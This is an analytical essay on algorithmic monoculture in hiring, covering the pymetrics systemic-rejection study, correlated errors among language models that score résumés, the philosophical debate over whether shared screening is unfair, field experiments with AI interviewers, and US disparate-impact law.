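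It is also unclear whether pymetrics did worse than the alternatives, since ordinary hiring has racial gaps too. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent over 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies, randomly assigning distinctively Black or White names. Employers contacted the Black-named applicants 2.1 percentage points less often, an impact ratio of roughly 0.92, and discriminated by race in at least 7% of the jobs. This ratio is not directly comparable with the pymetrics ratio, because Kline and colleagues varied the name on comparable applications while pymetrics scored real people. Still, Stanford HAI's statement that such tools "increase racial bias" goes beyond the pymetrics study, which did not compare them with an earlier hiring process.

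### The independence baseline

Somebody who applies for four jobs may be unlucky four times without any link between the employers. To separate bad luck from linked decisions, Bommasani and colleagues calculate an independence baseline, the rate of systemic rejection that would occur if each decision were statistically independent of the others. For $N$ people who each applied to the same number of positions, it is

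$$P_{\text{baseline}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j \in J_i}(1 - s_j)$$

Here $J_i$ is the set of positions that person $i$ applied to, and $s_j$ is the selection rate at position $j$. The formula multiplies the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then averages the products over people.

At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, if rejections were independent, an applicant to four positions would have about a 3% chance (0.418⁴) of being rejected from all of them, and an applicant to ten would have about a 0.02% chance. In the records, 10% of the people who applied to four positions received no recommendation from pymetrics for any of them, as did 4% of those who applied to ten.

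The contrast between 3% and 10% is only an illustration, because Bommasani and colleagues' baseline uses each position's rejection rate, not the overall average. If half of applicants apply only to positions that reject 20% of people, and the other half only to positions that reject 63.6%, the average is still 41.8%, but the chance of four independent rejections is 8%, not 3%. Even against the paper's baseline, the observed rate was higher for every number of applications, by much more than chance could explain.

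The 4% figure is much less reliable than the 10% figure because it rests on far fewer people. In the records, 84% of people applied to only one pymetrics position. About 3,600 of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, or 10%, got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the widely reported 4% is about 21 people. The formula also counts positions, not employers, so someone who tried four vacancies at one bank could be counted as rejected everywhere, which is a weaker form of exclusion than rejection by four companies.

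Different employers' decisions about the same applicant are linked mostly by the reuse of game results. When someone applied to two pymetrics clients, two different models usually scored the same results. If both models penalised, say, caution in the balloon game, a cautious player would do badly with both. Lichtenberg writes that such an applicant gets "the same score, twice", but that is true only where both clients use the same model. Only 42 models were shared in this way, linking 142 pairs of employers, and very few people applied to both employers in a pair.

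### The comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues then tested their baseline on the data of Kline and colleagues, in which 108 companies used a mixture of people and software and probably few of them shared a vendor. They treated résumés with the same name, sex, age group and other listed traits as one person. The baseline predicted that 57.7% of people with two applications would hear from nobody, and the observed figure was 58.2%. For people with four applications it predicted 33.3%, against an observed 28.9%, and for people with ten it predicted 6.4%, against an observed 3.2%. The differences over the whole range were no larger than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

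The experiment's design makes recruiters' decisions likely to be independent, which weakens the comparison. Kline and colleagues assigned the traits at random, gave each applicant relevant work experience near the job, and filled in any personality test so that the applicant passed. None of these applicants was consistently weak or strong, so recruiters had almost nothing to agree about. Real applicants do differ in this way. Some lack a skill that every employer wants, and ten careful recruiters who had never met would all reject them.

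A hypothetical example shows how much differences between applicants could matter. Suppose employers share no vendor, but one applicant in ten is so unsuitable that each employer has a 95% chance of rejecting her. To keep the average rejection rate at 41.8%, employers reject the other nine at a rate of about 36%. Then 9.6% of people who make four applications are rejected everywhere, as are 6% of those who make ten. The pymetrics figures were 10% and 4%. Differences between applicants could therefore produce numbers of this size without any monoculture. This does not show that they did, and people who play the games badly are not necessarily bad at the job. But comparing the results with the baseline does not show whether monoculture or differences between applicants caused them.

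The Kline experiment also found that the gap between Black and White contact rates varied little with the outside company that powered an employer's hiring website, whereas industry explained about half of the variation in the gap between firms. At least for race, then, sharing a tracking system did little to make employers behave alike.

### Would more applications help?

A model always gives the same gameplay the same score, so researchers can test how an applicant would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, 939 of whom got usable results. Each of those 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11%.

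This result counts against the idea of a blacklist, but it has limited practical value to the applicant, because the 52 models might be for jobs in another country or in a trade she doesn't know. The researchers therefore ran a more realistic version. For someone who had applied only for an analyst job at a bank, for example, they found everyone else that job's model had scored and added to her set all the models that had scored those people. This raised the average number of models within an applicant's reach from 1.23 to 145. They then picked models at random from each person's set and counted how many people got no recommendation.

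The rate fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, compared with 10 under independence. (The flat 41.8% rate would give eight, another sign that it understates the baseline.) By this measure, the models agree enough to make a search more than twice as long, though 0.1% is a very demanding target. In the actual records, only 19 people applied to 20 or more pymetrics positions, and a recommendation gets an application only as far as a recruiter. The simulation is therefore more useful as a measure of how much the models overlap than as a guide to how many applications to submit.

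### How far the results travel

The results show that shared screening can link rejections at large employers, but not how often other products do this. Other vendors may produce quite different patterns, because games yield one stable set of measurements per person, whereas résumé software reads a document that applicants can rewrite for each job. The records also end in 2022, and language models have since changed what screening software can do.

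Applicants may face the same screening errors even when employers use different vendors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. The researchers also had 20 models from five companies score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. Having the same developer added only 0.02, too little to distinguish from zero, and the correlation was higher between more accurate models.

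An employer that replaces one company's model with another's may therefore change its shortlist less than it expects. But human ratings of résumés are subjective. If the raters misjudged a candidate and all the models judged her correctly, the method would record this as a shared error. The link with accuracy suggests that current models agree even more, but Kim and colleagues could test only models from 2024 or earlier.

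Their simulation of a job market gives an idea of the consequences. Up to 20 firms hire for the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest:

| How the 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| Independently, at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
| All with the same model | 75% |

If 20 firms each interview a quarter of applicants and choose independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) are rejected by every firm. If the firms all use one ranking, they interview the same quarter, and the other 75% are rejected everywhere. Using a variety of models prevents most of this exclusion, but 20% of applicants are still rejected by every firm. Some of them may be people whom any sensible recruiter would turn down for that job.

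*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. It uses the same two families of multiple-choice tests as the earlier paper, which Garg also worked on, but allows for some questions being harder than others. Two models that both fail on hard questions will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. With this change, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative.

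That correction can also go too far. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Examined on their own, the 40 models seemed independent, because the method attributed every mistake they shared to the difficulty of the case. The agreement appeared only when the researchers added other types of model for comparison. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

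The pymetrics study uses the baseline of Bommasani and colleagues, which accounts for some positions being harder to get than others but not for some applicants being harder to place. It may therefore overstate the effect of sharing a vendor. A baseline that estimated each applicant's suitability from pymetrics scores alone could understate that effect, because it would treat the vendor's quirks as facts about the applicant. Separating the vendor's effect from the applicant's suitability requires outside information, such as another vendor's scores or performance at work. Bana suggests that employers let a random group of applicants through the first stage, whatever the software recommends, to see whether those it would have rejected are worse at the job.

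Linked rejections need not reduce the number of people hired. In a second simulation, Kim and colleagues had 60 applicants compete for jobs at 30 firms with one vacancy each. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the top-ranked people had several offers to choose from. Sending thirty applications instead of one doubled an applicant's chance of a job, whereas the chance rose sevenfold when firms chose at random. Employers did worse with a shared model because they missed more of the candidates whom the human raters had scored highest. The shared model also changed who got the jobs, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) focuses on that change, rather than the number of rejections, in the dispute over whether linked rejection is unjust.

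## Whether shared screening is unfair in itself

Software that passes every test for race and sex discrimination can still reject the same few people wherever they apply. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on the pymetrics study, and the law professor Deborah Hellman think this is unfair even if those people have nothing else in common. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan of MIT reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing one algorithm leaves no more people without work than using many different ones. This is right as long as employers fill every vacancy. Their argument is less convincing for people who stay out of work for years, and for the screening stage, before employers have filled any vacancies.

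### The objection from exclusion

Creel and Hellman accept that an employer who rejects someone for a pointless reason, such as the colour of her shoelaces, does not wrong her just by being arbitrary. Employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests well, and the next employer will have different quirks. That variety disappears when one algorithm replaces a thousand recruiters. In their example, a model's training data happen to include a few bad employees from one small college. The model learns to mark the college down, and its graduates then lose out with every employer that uses the software. Creel and Hellman argue that closing off so much of the labour market to someone needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that works may not be sufficiently justified, because only the employer's convenience supports it.

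Creel planned a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025) on whether such exclusion is unfair only when it coincides with bias. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan summarise, she argues that the harm goes beyond discrimination. She relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that a practice is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. On her account, people whom a shared algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject it, provided that some cheap and workable alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones. Creel proposes that each employer add some randomness to its screening.

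People often use "algorithmic blackballing" for all of this, but the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa coined the phrase for something narrower. Her paper *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (Ajunwa, 2021) describes an applicant, John, whose profile a hiring platform keeps after rejecting him. When he applies for a different job, the platform revives the old profile and rejects him again. If it sells the profile, other employers can use it to reject him too. Ajunwa objects that John supplied the information for one job only, and that he gets no chance to show a new qualification. She wants limits on keeping and trading such evaluations, and unions could negotiate these limits. Her complaint applies to pymetrics's reuse of old game results, but not to two employers that each score a fresh CV with the same software.

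In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) start from the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and firmly bars the way. It is legitimate if there is a good justification for it. They think severity alone can justify intervening. They use an example that goes back to Bernard Williams, in which a society gives all its rewards to warriors and picks them by a contest at sixteen. Training every child equally would make the contest fairer, but a gifted craftsman would still get none of the rewards.

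They list five things that could be plural: the algorithms' components, the criteria, the decision processes, the decision-makers and the opportunities. Only the plurality of opportunities matters in itself. They imagine a society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. That society offers plural opportunities even though it has a single decision-maker. A hundred vendors that all favoured the same people would not offer plural opportunities.

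### The case for a lottery

Creel's case for randomness draws on the philosopher John Broome. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, Broome thinks fairness requires giving them equal chances. He finds it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should get no chance at all, so he proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to hiring. If $c_i$ is the strength of applicant $i$'s claim, her chance of getting a single vacancy is

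$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

In a lottery weighted by strength of claim, applicants with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would have chances of 50%, 33% and 17%. For a second vacancy, the employer would draw again between the remaining two. For the first vacancy, the person hired would have an average claim of 0.7, compared with 0.9 if the employer always chose the strongest applicant. Few employers would accept that loss, and their customers and staff might object to it too.

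The argument is more persuasive where the software cannot distinguish between applicants. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give different results for a particular person, and in that case her result depends on which one the vendor chose. Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several such models and picking one at random for each decision. An employer could also randomise only the decisions about applicants near the cut-off. Under a fixed cut-off like the one pymetrics used, an applicant just below it fails every time the same model scores her. If four employers each independently gave applicants near the cut-off a 50% chance of passing, only about 6% of those applicants would fail at all four. Employers would lose little if such small differences in score are weak evidence of who is better.

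### Counting the people who go without

Creel holds that an applicant has had a chance at a job if her score guarantees that a person will consider her. Hedden and Raghavan think this is the wrong measure, because a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that passing the screening can help someone who is not hired, for instance by giving her interview practice, but it does her little good if she gets no interview and never learns that she passed. They therefore count jobs rather than screenings passed. They also assume that algorithms rank every candidate and make every hire, reasoning that if this extreme case is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too.

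In their model, a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first may be the top choice at the second. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will not be hired, whichever algorithms the firms use. The critics wrongly assume that under polyculture a candidate misses out only if every algorithm ranks her at the bottom.

Take three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 choosing first. There are six ways to rank three people. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without when she comes third, which happens in 2 of the 6. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs:

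| Firm 1 hires | Firm 1's rankings with this result | Firm 2's rankings that pass over C | Pairs that leave C without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 (B above C) | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 (A above C) | 6 |
| C | 2 | None, as C has a job | 0 |

C gets no job in 12 of the 36 cases, again one in three. The candidates' chances had to be equal because the example treats every ranking as equally likely. With two jobs for three people, each must miss out a third of the time. The example corrects an easy mistake, but it is not evidence about real applicants, because employers do not rank them at random.

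Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument about whole groups. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a group is certain to get no jobs when all employers use the same algorithm, but might get some when they use different ones. If no algorithm is that biased, using the same one rules out this outcome, but using different ones could still produce it by accident. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think either case is more realistic.

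But total exclusion of a race or sex is rare, and a group that gets two-thirds of the jobs it should would not show up in this count. The gaps in the pymetrics records are partial ones like this. Using many vendors won't help with such gaps if the vendors' biases point the same way, but otherwise some of the biases will cancel out across the market.

They also answer the argument that fairness requires giving every applicant a chance. Job applicants differ in merit, so their claims are unequal, and Broome offers little argument for giving weaker claims a chance. Even if he is right, a system that gives everybody a chance may be further from fairness than one that does not. Suppose two applicants ought to have chances of 90% and 10%. Giving the first the job outright comes closer to that than tossing a coin. This is an objection to an even lottery, but a weighted lottery could give both applicants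 exactly the chances they ought to have.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse hires

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics have a stronger argument about information, which Raghavan helped to make. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, with the order of hiring set at random. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would get that recruiter's first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person.

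A firm is equally likely to hire first or second, so it considers both cases. Let $U_A$ and $U_H$ be the expected quality of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm or its own (human) recruiter. Let $U_{AH}$ be the expected quality of the second firm's hire when the first used the algorithm and the second its recruiter, and so on. If the other firm uses the algorithm, it pays to do the same when

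$$U_A + U_{AA} > U_H + U_{AH}$$

If the algorithm is only slightly better than the recruiters, this may be false. As its accuracy rises, there comes a point at which the two sides are equal. At that point the total quality of the two hires, $W$, compares as follows:

$$W_{AA} = U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH} = W_{HH}$$

The last step holds because a competitor with a more accurate ranking hires better people and leaves the second firm a weaker pool. If the algorithm is then made slightly more accurate, each firm does best to use it whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey longer. Neither firm gains by giving up the algorithm alone, which is a traditional reason for a rule that binds all firms.

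The calculated losses are small, however. In one example with three candidates and bell-curve errors, the two hires are about 4% worse. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, sharing it is better for everyone. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. In some constructed cases, though, the firms hire workers who cost more than they produce.

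*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much monoculture can reduce overall welfare in a hiring market of this type, and concludes that the risk does not seem grave. According to Hedden and Raghavan, when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. That limit allows for a large loss, but Hedden and Raghavan expect the gap to be much smaller outside contrived cases.

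### Many noisy judges

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find a larger effect with many firms. Every firm wants the best applicants but measures their quality with some random error. If the firms share an algorithm, they share the error. If they judge separately, an applicant gets a job when her highest score clears the bar. With enough firms, the best applicants almost always clear it somewhere and the others almost never do, even though any single firm's scores are unreliable.

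This strengthens the exclusion objection. The same number of people go without jobs under a shared algorithm, but more of them are people whom firms would have hired if they had known them better. As in Kim and colleagues' simulation, the people who find work under a shared algorithm get jobs they like better, and extra applications help less. Peng and Garg add that some strong applicants face a higher risk of having no job at all. Because extra applications help less, people who have the means to apply widely lose some of their advantage, but a rejected applicant can also do less to improve her chances.

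The result depends on the errors being independent and rarely huge. Hedden and Raghavan note later work by the same researchers showing that a market with many separate judges ends up close to a lottery if large overestimates are common enough. It is also doubtful that the errors are independent, because recruiters share prejudices, such as a preference for good-looking candidates, and Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. A market with twenty vendors might therefore provide only a few independent opinions.

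Shared software may also stop employers from finding out about people they have overlooked. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a platform may rate her as a weak candidate and stop showing her. Hedden and Raghavan call this perhaps the most compelling objection and test it in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms always hired whoever looked best, and learned only how their own hires performed. Firms that started with separate information made better hires than firms that started with the same information, and their combined records identified the best candidates more reliably. The effect may be weaker in practice, since large platforms already deliberately show some less proven candidates.

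### Pooling the algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single system can use all the information held by separate ones. An ensemble combines several algorithms, for example by averaging their scores. If every firm uses the combined ranking, the result is a monoculture with the information of a polyculture. They simulated 1,000 candidates, with scoring errors half as large as the typical spread in quality. The ensemble produced the best hires, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse. The ensemble did best because every decision drew on all the scores, while a firm judging separately had only its own. In the simulation of repeated hiring, the ensemble also led to much better hires than separate information did.

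This shows that shared screening can be accurate, but not that the software applicants meet is any good, since it usually comes from one vendor with one method. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that if one algorithm uses a personality test and another reads social media, a combined one has to do both for every applicant, and the improvement may not be worth the cost. Combining the judgement of human recruiters would mean asking all of them, which defeats the purpose of the software. Competing vendors also have little reason to share their scores, and a system that collected everyone's evaluations in one place would come close to what Ajunwa wants to prevent.

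### Where the assumptions matter

The claim that the same number of people go without, whether or not firms share software, assumes a fixed number of places. The number of jobs is fixed, but the number of people who pass screening often isn't, because a fixed cut-off lets through everyone above it. Suppose 20 firms have one vacancy each, the same 1,000 people apply to all of them, and the software passes half. With shared software, all 20 recruiters look at the same 500 people and nobody looks at the rest. With independent software, practically every applicant is seen by about ten recruiters, and each recruiter still has only 500 applications to read. Twenty people get jobs in both cases. But if the recruiters know anything that the software doesn't take into account, some of the jobs will go to people the shared software would have hidden from all of them. Hedden and Raghavan say that passing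 the screening matters mainly when it changes who gets hired, and here it does. Creel is therefore right to care about it, even though "a chance" is a poor name for what the applicant gains.

Employers may also fail to fill their posts. Suppose ten firms with one vacancy each have time to make a single offer, and all ten choose the same top-ranked person. Nine posts stay empty, though the firms could have filled all ten by spreading their offers over the top ten candidates. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) show that when firms chase the same candidates, total welfare can improve drastically if they act strategically on the algorithm's output instead of simply following it. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this congestion is an exception to their count. The congestion is probably temporary in most markets, because a firm that loses its first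 choice can move down the list. A vendor that supplied all ten firms could spread the offers for them, but it would then decide which employers an applicant meets.

The third difficulty is that unemployment is a much heavier burden when the same ten people are out of work for two years than when a different ten are out of work each year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that shared screening makes such repeated unemployment more likely. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C while Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so that B is not hired. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is again not hired, whereas a shared ranking that changed who came last would always change who missed out. They add that a more accurate system tends to pick the same people year after year, so a polyculture that is good at finding talent could also entrench unemployment.

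Hedden and Raghavan also assume that any decent algorithm responds to things that change, such as new credentials and recent job performance, but this is doubtful. While pymetrics was reusing an applicant's old game results, nothing she did could improve them, and recent job performance changes only for people who have a job. Jain, Creel and Wilson describe a "Matthew effect", in which getting one opportunity makes the next more likely. Similarly, a gap in a CV makes the next opportunity less likely. Separate algorithms that all penalised gaps would do as much damage as one shared algorithm, so this is partly an objection to how software treats time out of work. Hedden and Raghavan say that their discussion is theoretical and call for studies of markets that move towards or away from monoculture.

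The hardest case for the law is people outside any protected group. Graduates of one small college, or people who play a balloon game cautiously, cannot bring a discrimination claim on that ground. Hedden and Raghavan could answer that every hiring system leaves some unprotected people out, and that using many algorithms only makes them harder to identify. This is a good answer for a single round of hiring, because Creel's argument requires an alternative that shuts out fewer people, and using different algorithms only shuts out different people. Over several rounds, though, different algorithms or randomness may reduce the number of people who are rejected every time. Creel's contractualist argument therefore still holds in a narrower form, as an objection to making the same people bear all the harm from a system's mistakes.

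### What each view asks of the law

The critics' remedies are meant to make rejections less alike. Creel and Hellman would make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate a sector of hiring. This would probably achieve less than it seems to, because different vendors' models can make the same mistakes. The test in *Algorithmic Pluralism* leads to a better-aimed duty, which is to find out whether the same people keep failing and to change the system if they do. That duty has to fall on vendors or a regulator, because no single employer can see what happened to an applicant elsewhere. A duty to randomise close calls would be cheaper, and each employer could carry it out alone. It would also have to let vendors show how strongly a score separates one applicant from another, or the lottery would include plainly unsuitable people.

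Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when firms share one ranking, because the results follow directly from it, whereas with many rankings the results depend on how the rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire. The pymetrics study supports them in part. One vendor's records let researchers compare positions at many employers, which would have been very difficult if each employer had screened in its own way. But the vendor had built hundreds of models, so there was no single ranking to check, and it shared the records voluntarily. If ease of checking is a reason to tolerate shared screening, the law has to ensure that somebody can check it.

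The two kinds of remedy can conflict. Randomness makes an individual rejection harder to explain, although an inspector can still compare groups if the vendor records the odds it used. Limits on keeping applicants' data protect people like John but remove evidence. Ajunwa would resolve this by removing names from the data and totalling it by group. Those totals are enough to compare races or sexes, but not to show whether the same person was rejected everywhere. To check that, an inspector needs a code that links a person's applications without revealing who they are.

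Neither side's argument supports a ban on shared software, and Hedden and Raghavan would leave much to employers' self-interest. They argue that a firm gains an advantage if it can spot good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks, so a monoculture can last only if it is accurate enough that other firms would gain little by screening differently.

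## The case for leaving hiring software to employers and the courts

Hedden and Raghavan's trust in employers' self-interest is part of a broader view that hiring software is each firm's own tool and needs no supervision beyond the firm and the courts. The employer makes the hire, pays for a bad one, and is liable for discrimination whether a recruiter or a program did the screening. Several field experiments support the trust in employers, since automated interviews led to better results than the usual process. The case for relying on the courts is weaker, because the main American lawsuit against a vendor, *Mobley v. Workday*, is nearly four years old and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

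### The firm-tool view

An employer knows what a job requires, sees who does it well and loses money on hiring mistakes. Birbal's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a US House subcommittee puts the cost of a poor hire at up to five times the annual salary, without giving a source. Birbal spoke for the CHRO Association, which represents the heads of human resources at nearly 400 large companies. The association, then called the HR Policy Association (2023), had argued that companies already have a "major incentive to hire good candidates". Vendors share that incentive, because an employer that gets weak candidates from one product can buy another. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites a count of over 250 commercial AI tools for human resources. Such competition does little for good applicants whom the software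 wrongly rejects, because an employer with thousands to choose from loses little by rejecting them.

A better argument compares the software with the recruiters it replaces. In *Written Testimony* to another House subcommittee, Kelley (2026) warns that heavy regulation would push employers back towards subjective human judgment, which he regards as the source of many discrimination complaints. Recruiters are also hard to examine. Privacy International found Talenteria's uneven marking by submitting ten identical CVs, but a recruiter would notice that the CVs were identical. An inspector with access to the software can also change one line of a CV, run it again and see how the score changes. Such tests require access, however, and the HR Policy Association conceded in 2023 that some vendors are "unwilling to share information that would enable independent review". In the same year, the association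 urged the federal government not to require third-party audits of employers.

Kelley's main argument is that the conduct is old even if the technology is new, and that "there is no regulatory vacuum". A video interview tool that marks down people who don't hold eye contact may unlawfully disadvantage applicants with autism or impaired vision, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) already covers that. The ADA also covers a filter that rejects applicants who can't stand for 30 minutes and doesn't offer them an accommodation. Kelley thinks AI-specific laws mostly create confusion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) calls the cost of complying with such state laws "a tax on Main Street businesses".

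Academic arguments for this view come largely from lawyers on the employers' side. Kelley and Rogers (2025), in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, recommend that Congress override state and local AI laws or impose a moratorium on them, and that employers regulate themselves in the meantime. Kelley is a partner at Littler Mendelson, which represents employers. Rogers runs the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, though the article gives his personal views. Their best evidence is the record of the new laws. Colorado's governor asked the legislature to "fine tune" the state's AI Act on the day he signed it. New York City requires annual bias audits, but Kelley cites a study in which only 18 of 391 employers had published one.

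But the New York figure is a problem for them. If 95% of employers published nothing when the law required it, it is hard to expect much from voluntary disclosure. Most of the 391 may have used no software that the law covers, but in that case the figure is weak evidence about both regulation and voluntary disclosure.

### What the hiring experiments found

The largest experiment took place in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff for other companies and received 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level postings. According to Zhao and Wei, 67,056 of these were eligible, and Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or to the AI. Both interviewers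 followed the same question guide. Applicants then took a standardised test, and a human recruiter made every hiring decision.

Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of applicants in the human-interview group and 9.73% in the AI group, or about ten more people per thousand. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. PSG's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and applicants interviewed by it reported gender discrimination about half as often (3.30% against 5.98%). However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised version of the study, adds that the people hired from the AI group were no less productive.

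This is good evidence that an AI can ask the questions. It is not evidence about software that decides who gets through, because recruiters kept that job. The design also changed two things at once. In the human group, recruiters judged only the interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they judged conversations they had taken no part in. Some of the gain may come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could also do with two people. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, thinks the technology suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

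In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested what an AI interview adds to a résumé. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. In the first of two trials, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Recruiters for half of the applicants saw the résumé, an automatic résumé score and a report on the interview, while recruiters for the other half saw only the résumé and the score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which group they came from.

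In the second trial, a posting for a junior software engineer drew 36,838 applications. The researchers removed people who had applied more than once, leaving 34,493. They assigned 25,536 to a process that began with the AI interview and 8,957 to ordinary screening. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group.

| | Finalists | Passed, ordinary screening | Passed, with AI interview | Gap in points (standard error) |
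|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 140 | 28.6% | About 46% | 17.5 (8.5) |
| Second trial | 70 | 34.3% | About 54% | 20.0 (11.8) |

These figures count finalists who missed the last interview as failures. The second trial's main result is only 19 passes against 12, despite the trial's apparent size. When Aka and colleagues shuffled the group labels at random, a gap that large came up about 15% of the time. That fell to about 3% when they adjusted for résumé scores, age and gender. The AI group's recruiters also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from, which, based on one simulation, could account for 4.5 points of the gap.

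The report's main use seems to have been catching false claims. In the second trial, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An outside engineer who read 60 transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of its skill judgements. The researchers regard the results as the upper end of what AI interviews can deliver, because résumés are least informative about junior candidates.

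Three-quarters of those invited never completed the interview. The others spent about 4,170 hours on it in total, which the researchers estimate saved recruiters 78 hours, so applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved. Employers do not pay for applicants' time. Someone who sends 50 applications to firms with a similar requirement would spend more than 33 hours in AI interviews, and no experiment inside a single firm would detect that total.

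*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the software's own judgement. Over 3,000 people applied for three kinds of tech job in the United States, and professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews. Shortlists based on the AI's scores had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more people from underrepresented minorities than those based on the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended heavily on the answer to the first question. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work a year later and at what level.

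That last finding is the strongest support for the claim that software judges better, but most Fortune 100 companies use this tool. If employers rejected applicants because of low scores, the scores would predict employment even if they were wrong about ability. The study followed people's careers, not their performance at work, so it can't rule this out. Recorded interviews with no interviewer present also cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 for a live online interview, and the drop was largest among women.

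Each of these experiments changed one recruiter's process while the rest of the market stayed the same. An applicant whom PSG's AI interviewed badly could try another call centre with a human interviewer. If every call centre used the same system, applying elsewhere would no longer help her, but the comparison within PSG would look the same. So the trials support employers' freedom to use these tools but do not test whether shared tools need a supervisor.

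### How disparate-impact law works

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating similar people differently because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that falls disproportionately on one group, and it needs no proof of intent. Complaints about hiring software are mostly of the second kind, since few vendors give their models applicants' race or sex. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A case has three steps:

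1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows, usually with selection rates, that it causes the gap. If she can't separate the parts of the process for analysis, she may treat them as one practice.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance with a study showing that people who score higher do the work better.
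3. Even if the employer proves this, the applicant wins if she shows that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it.

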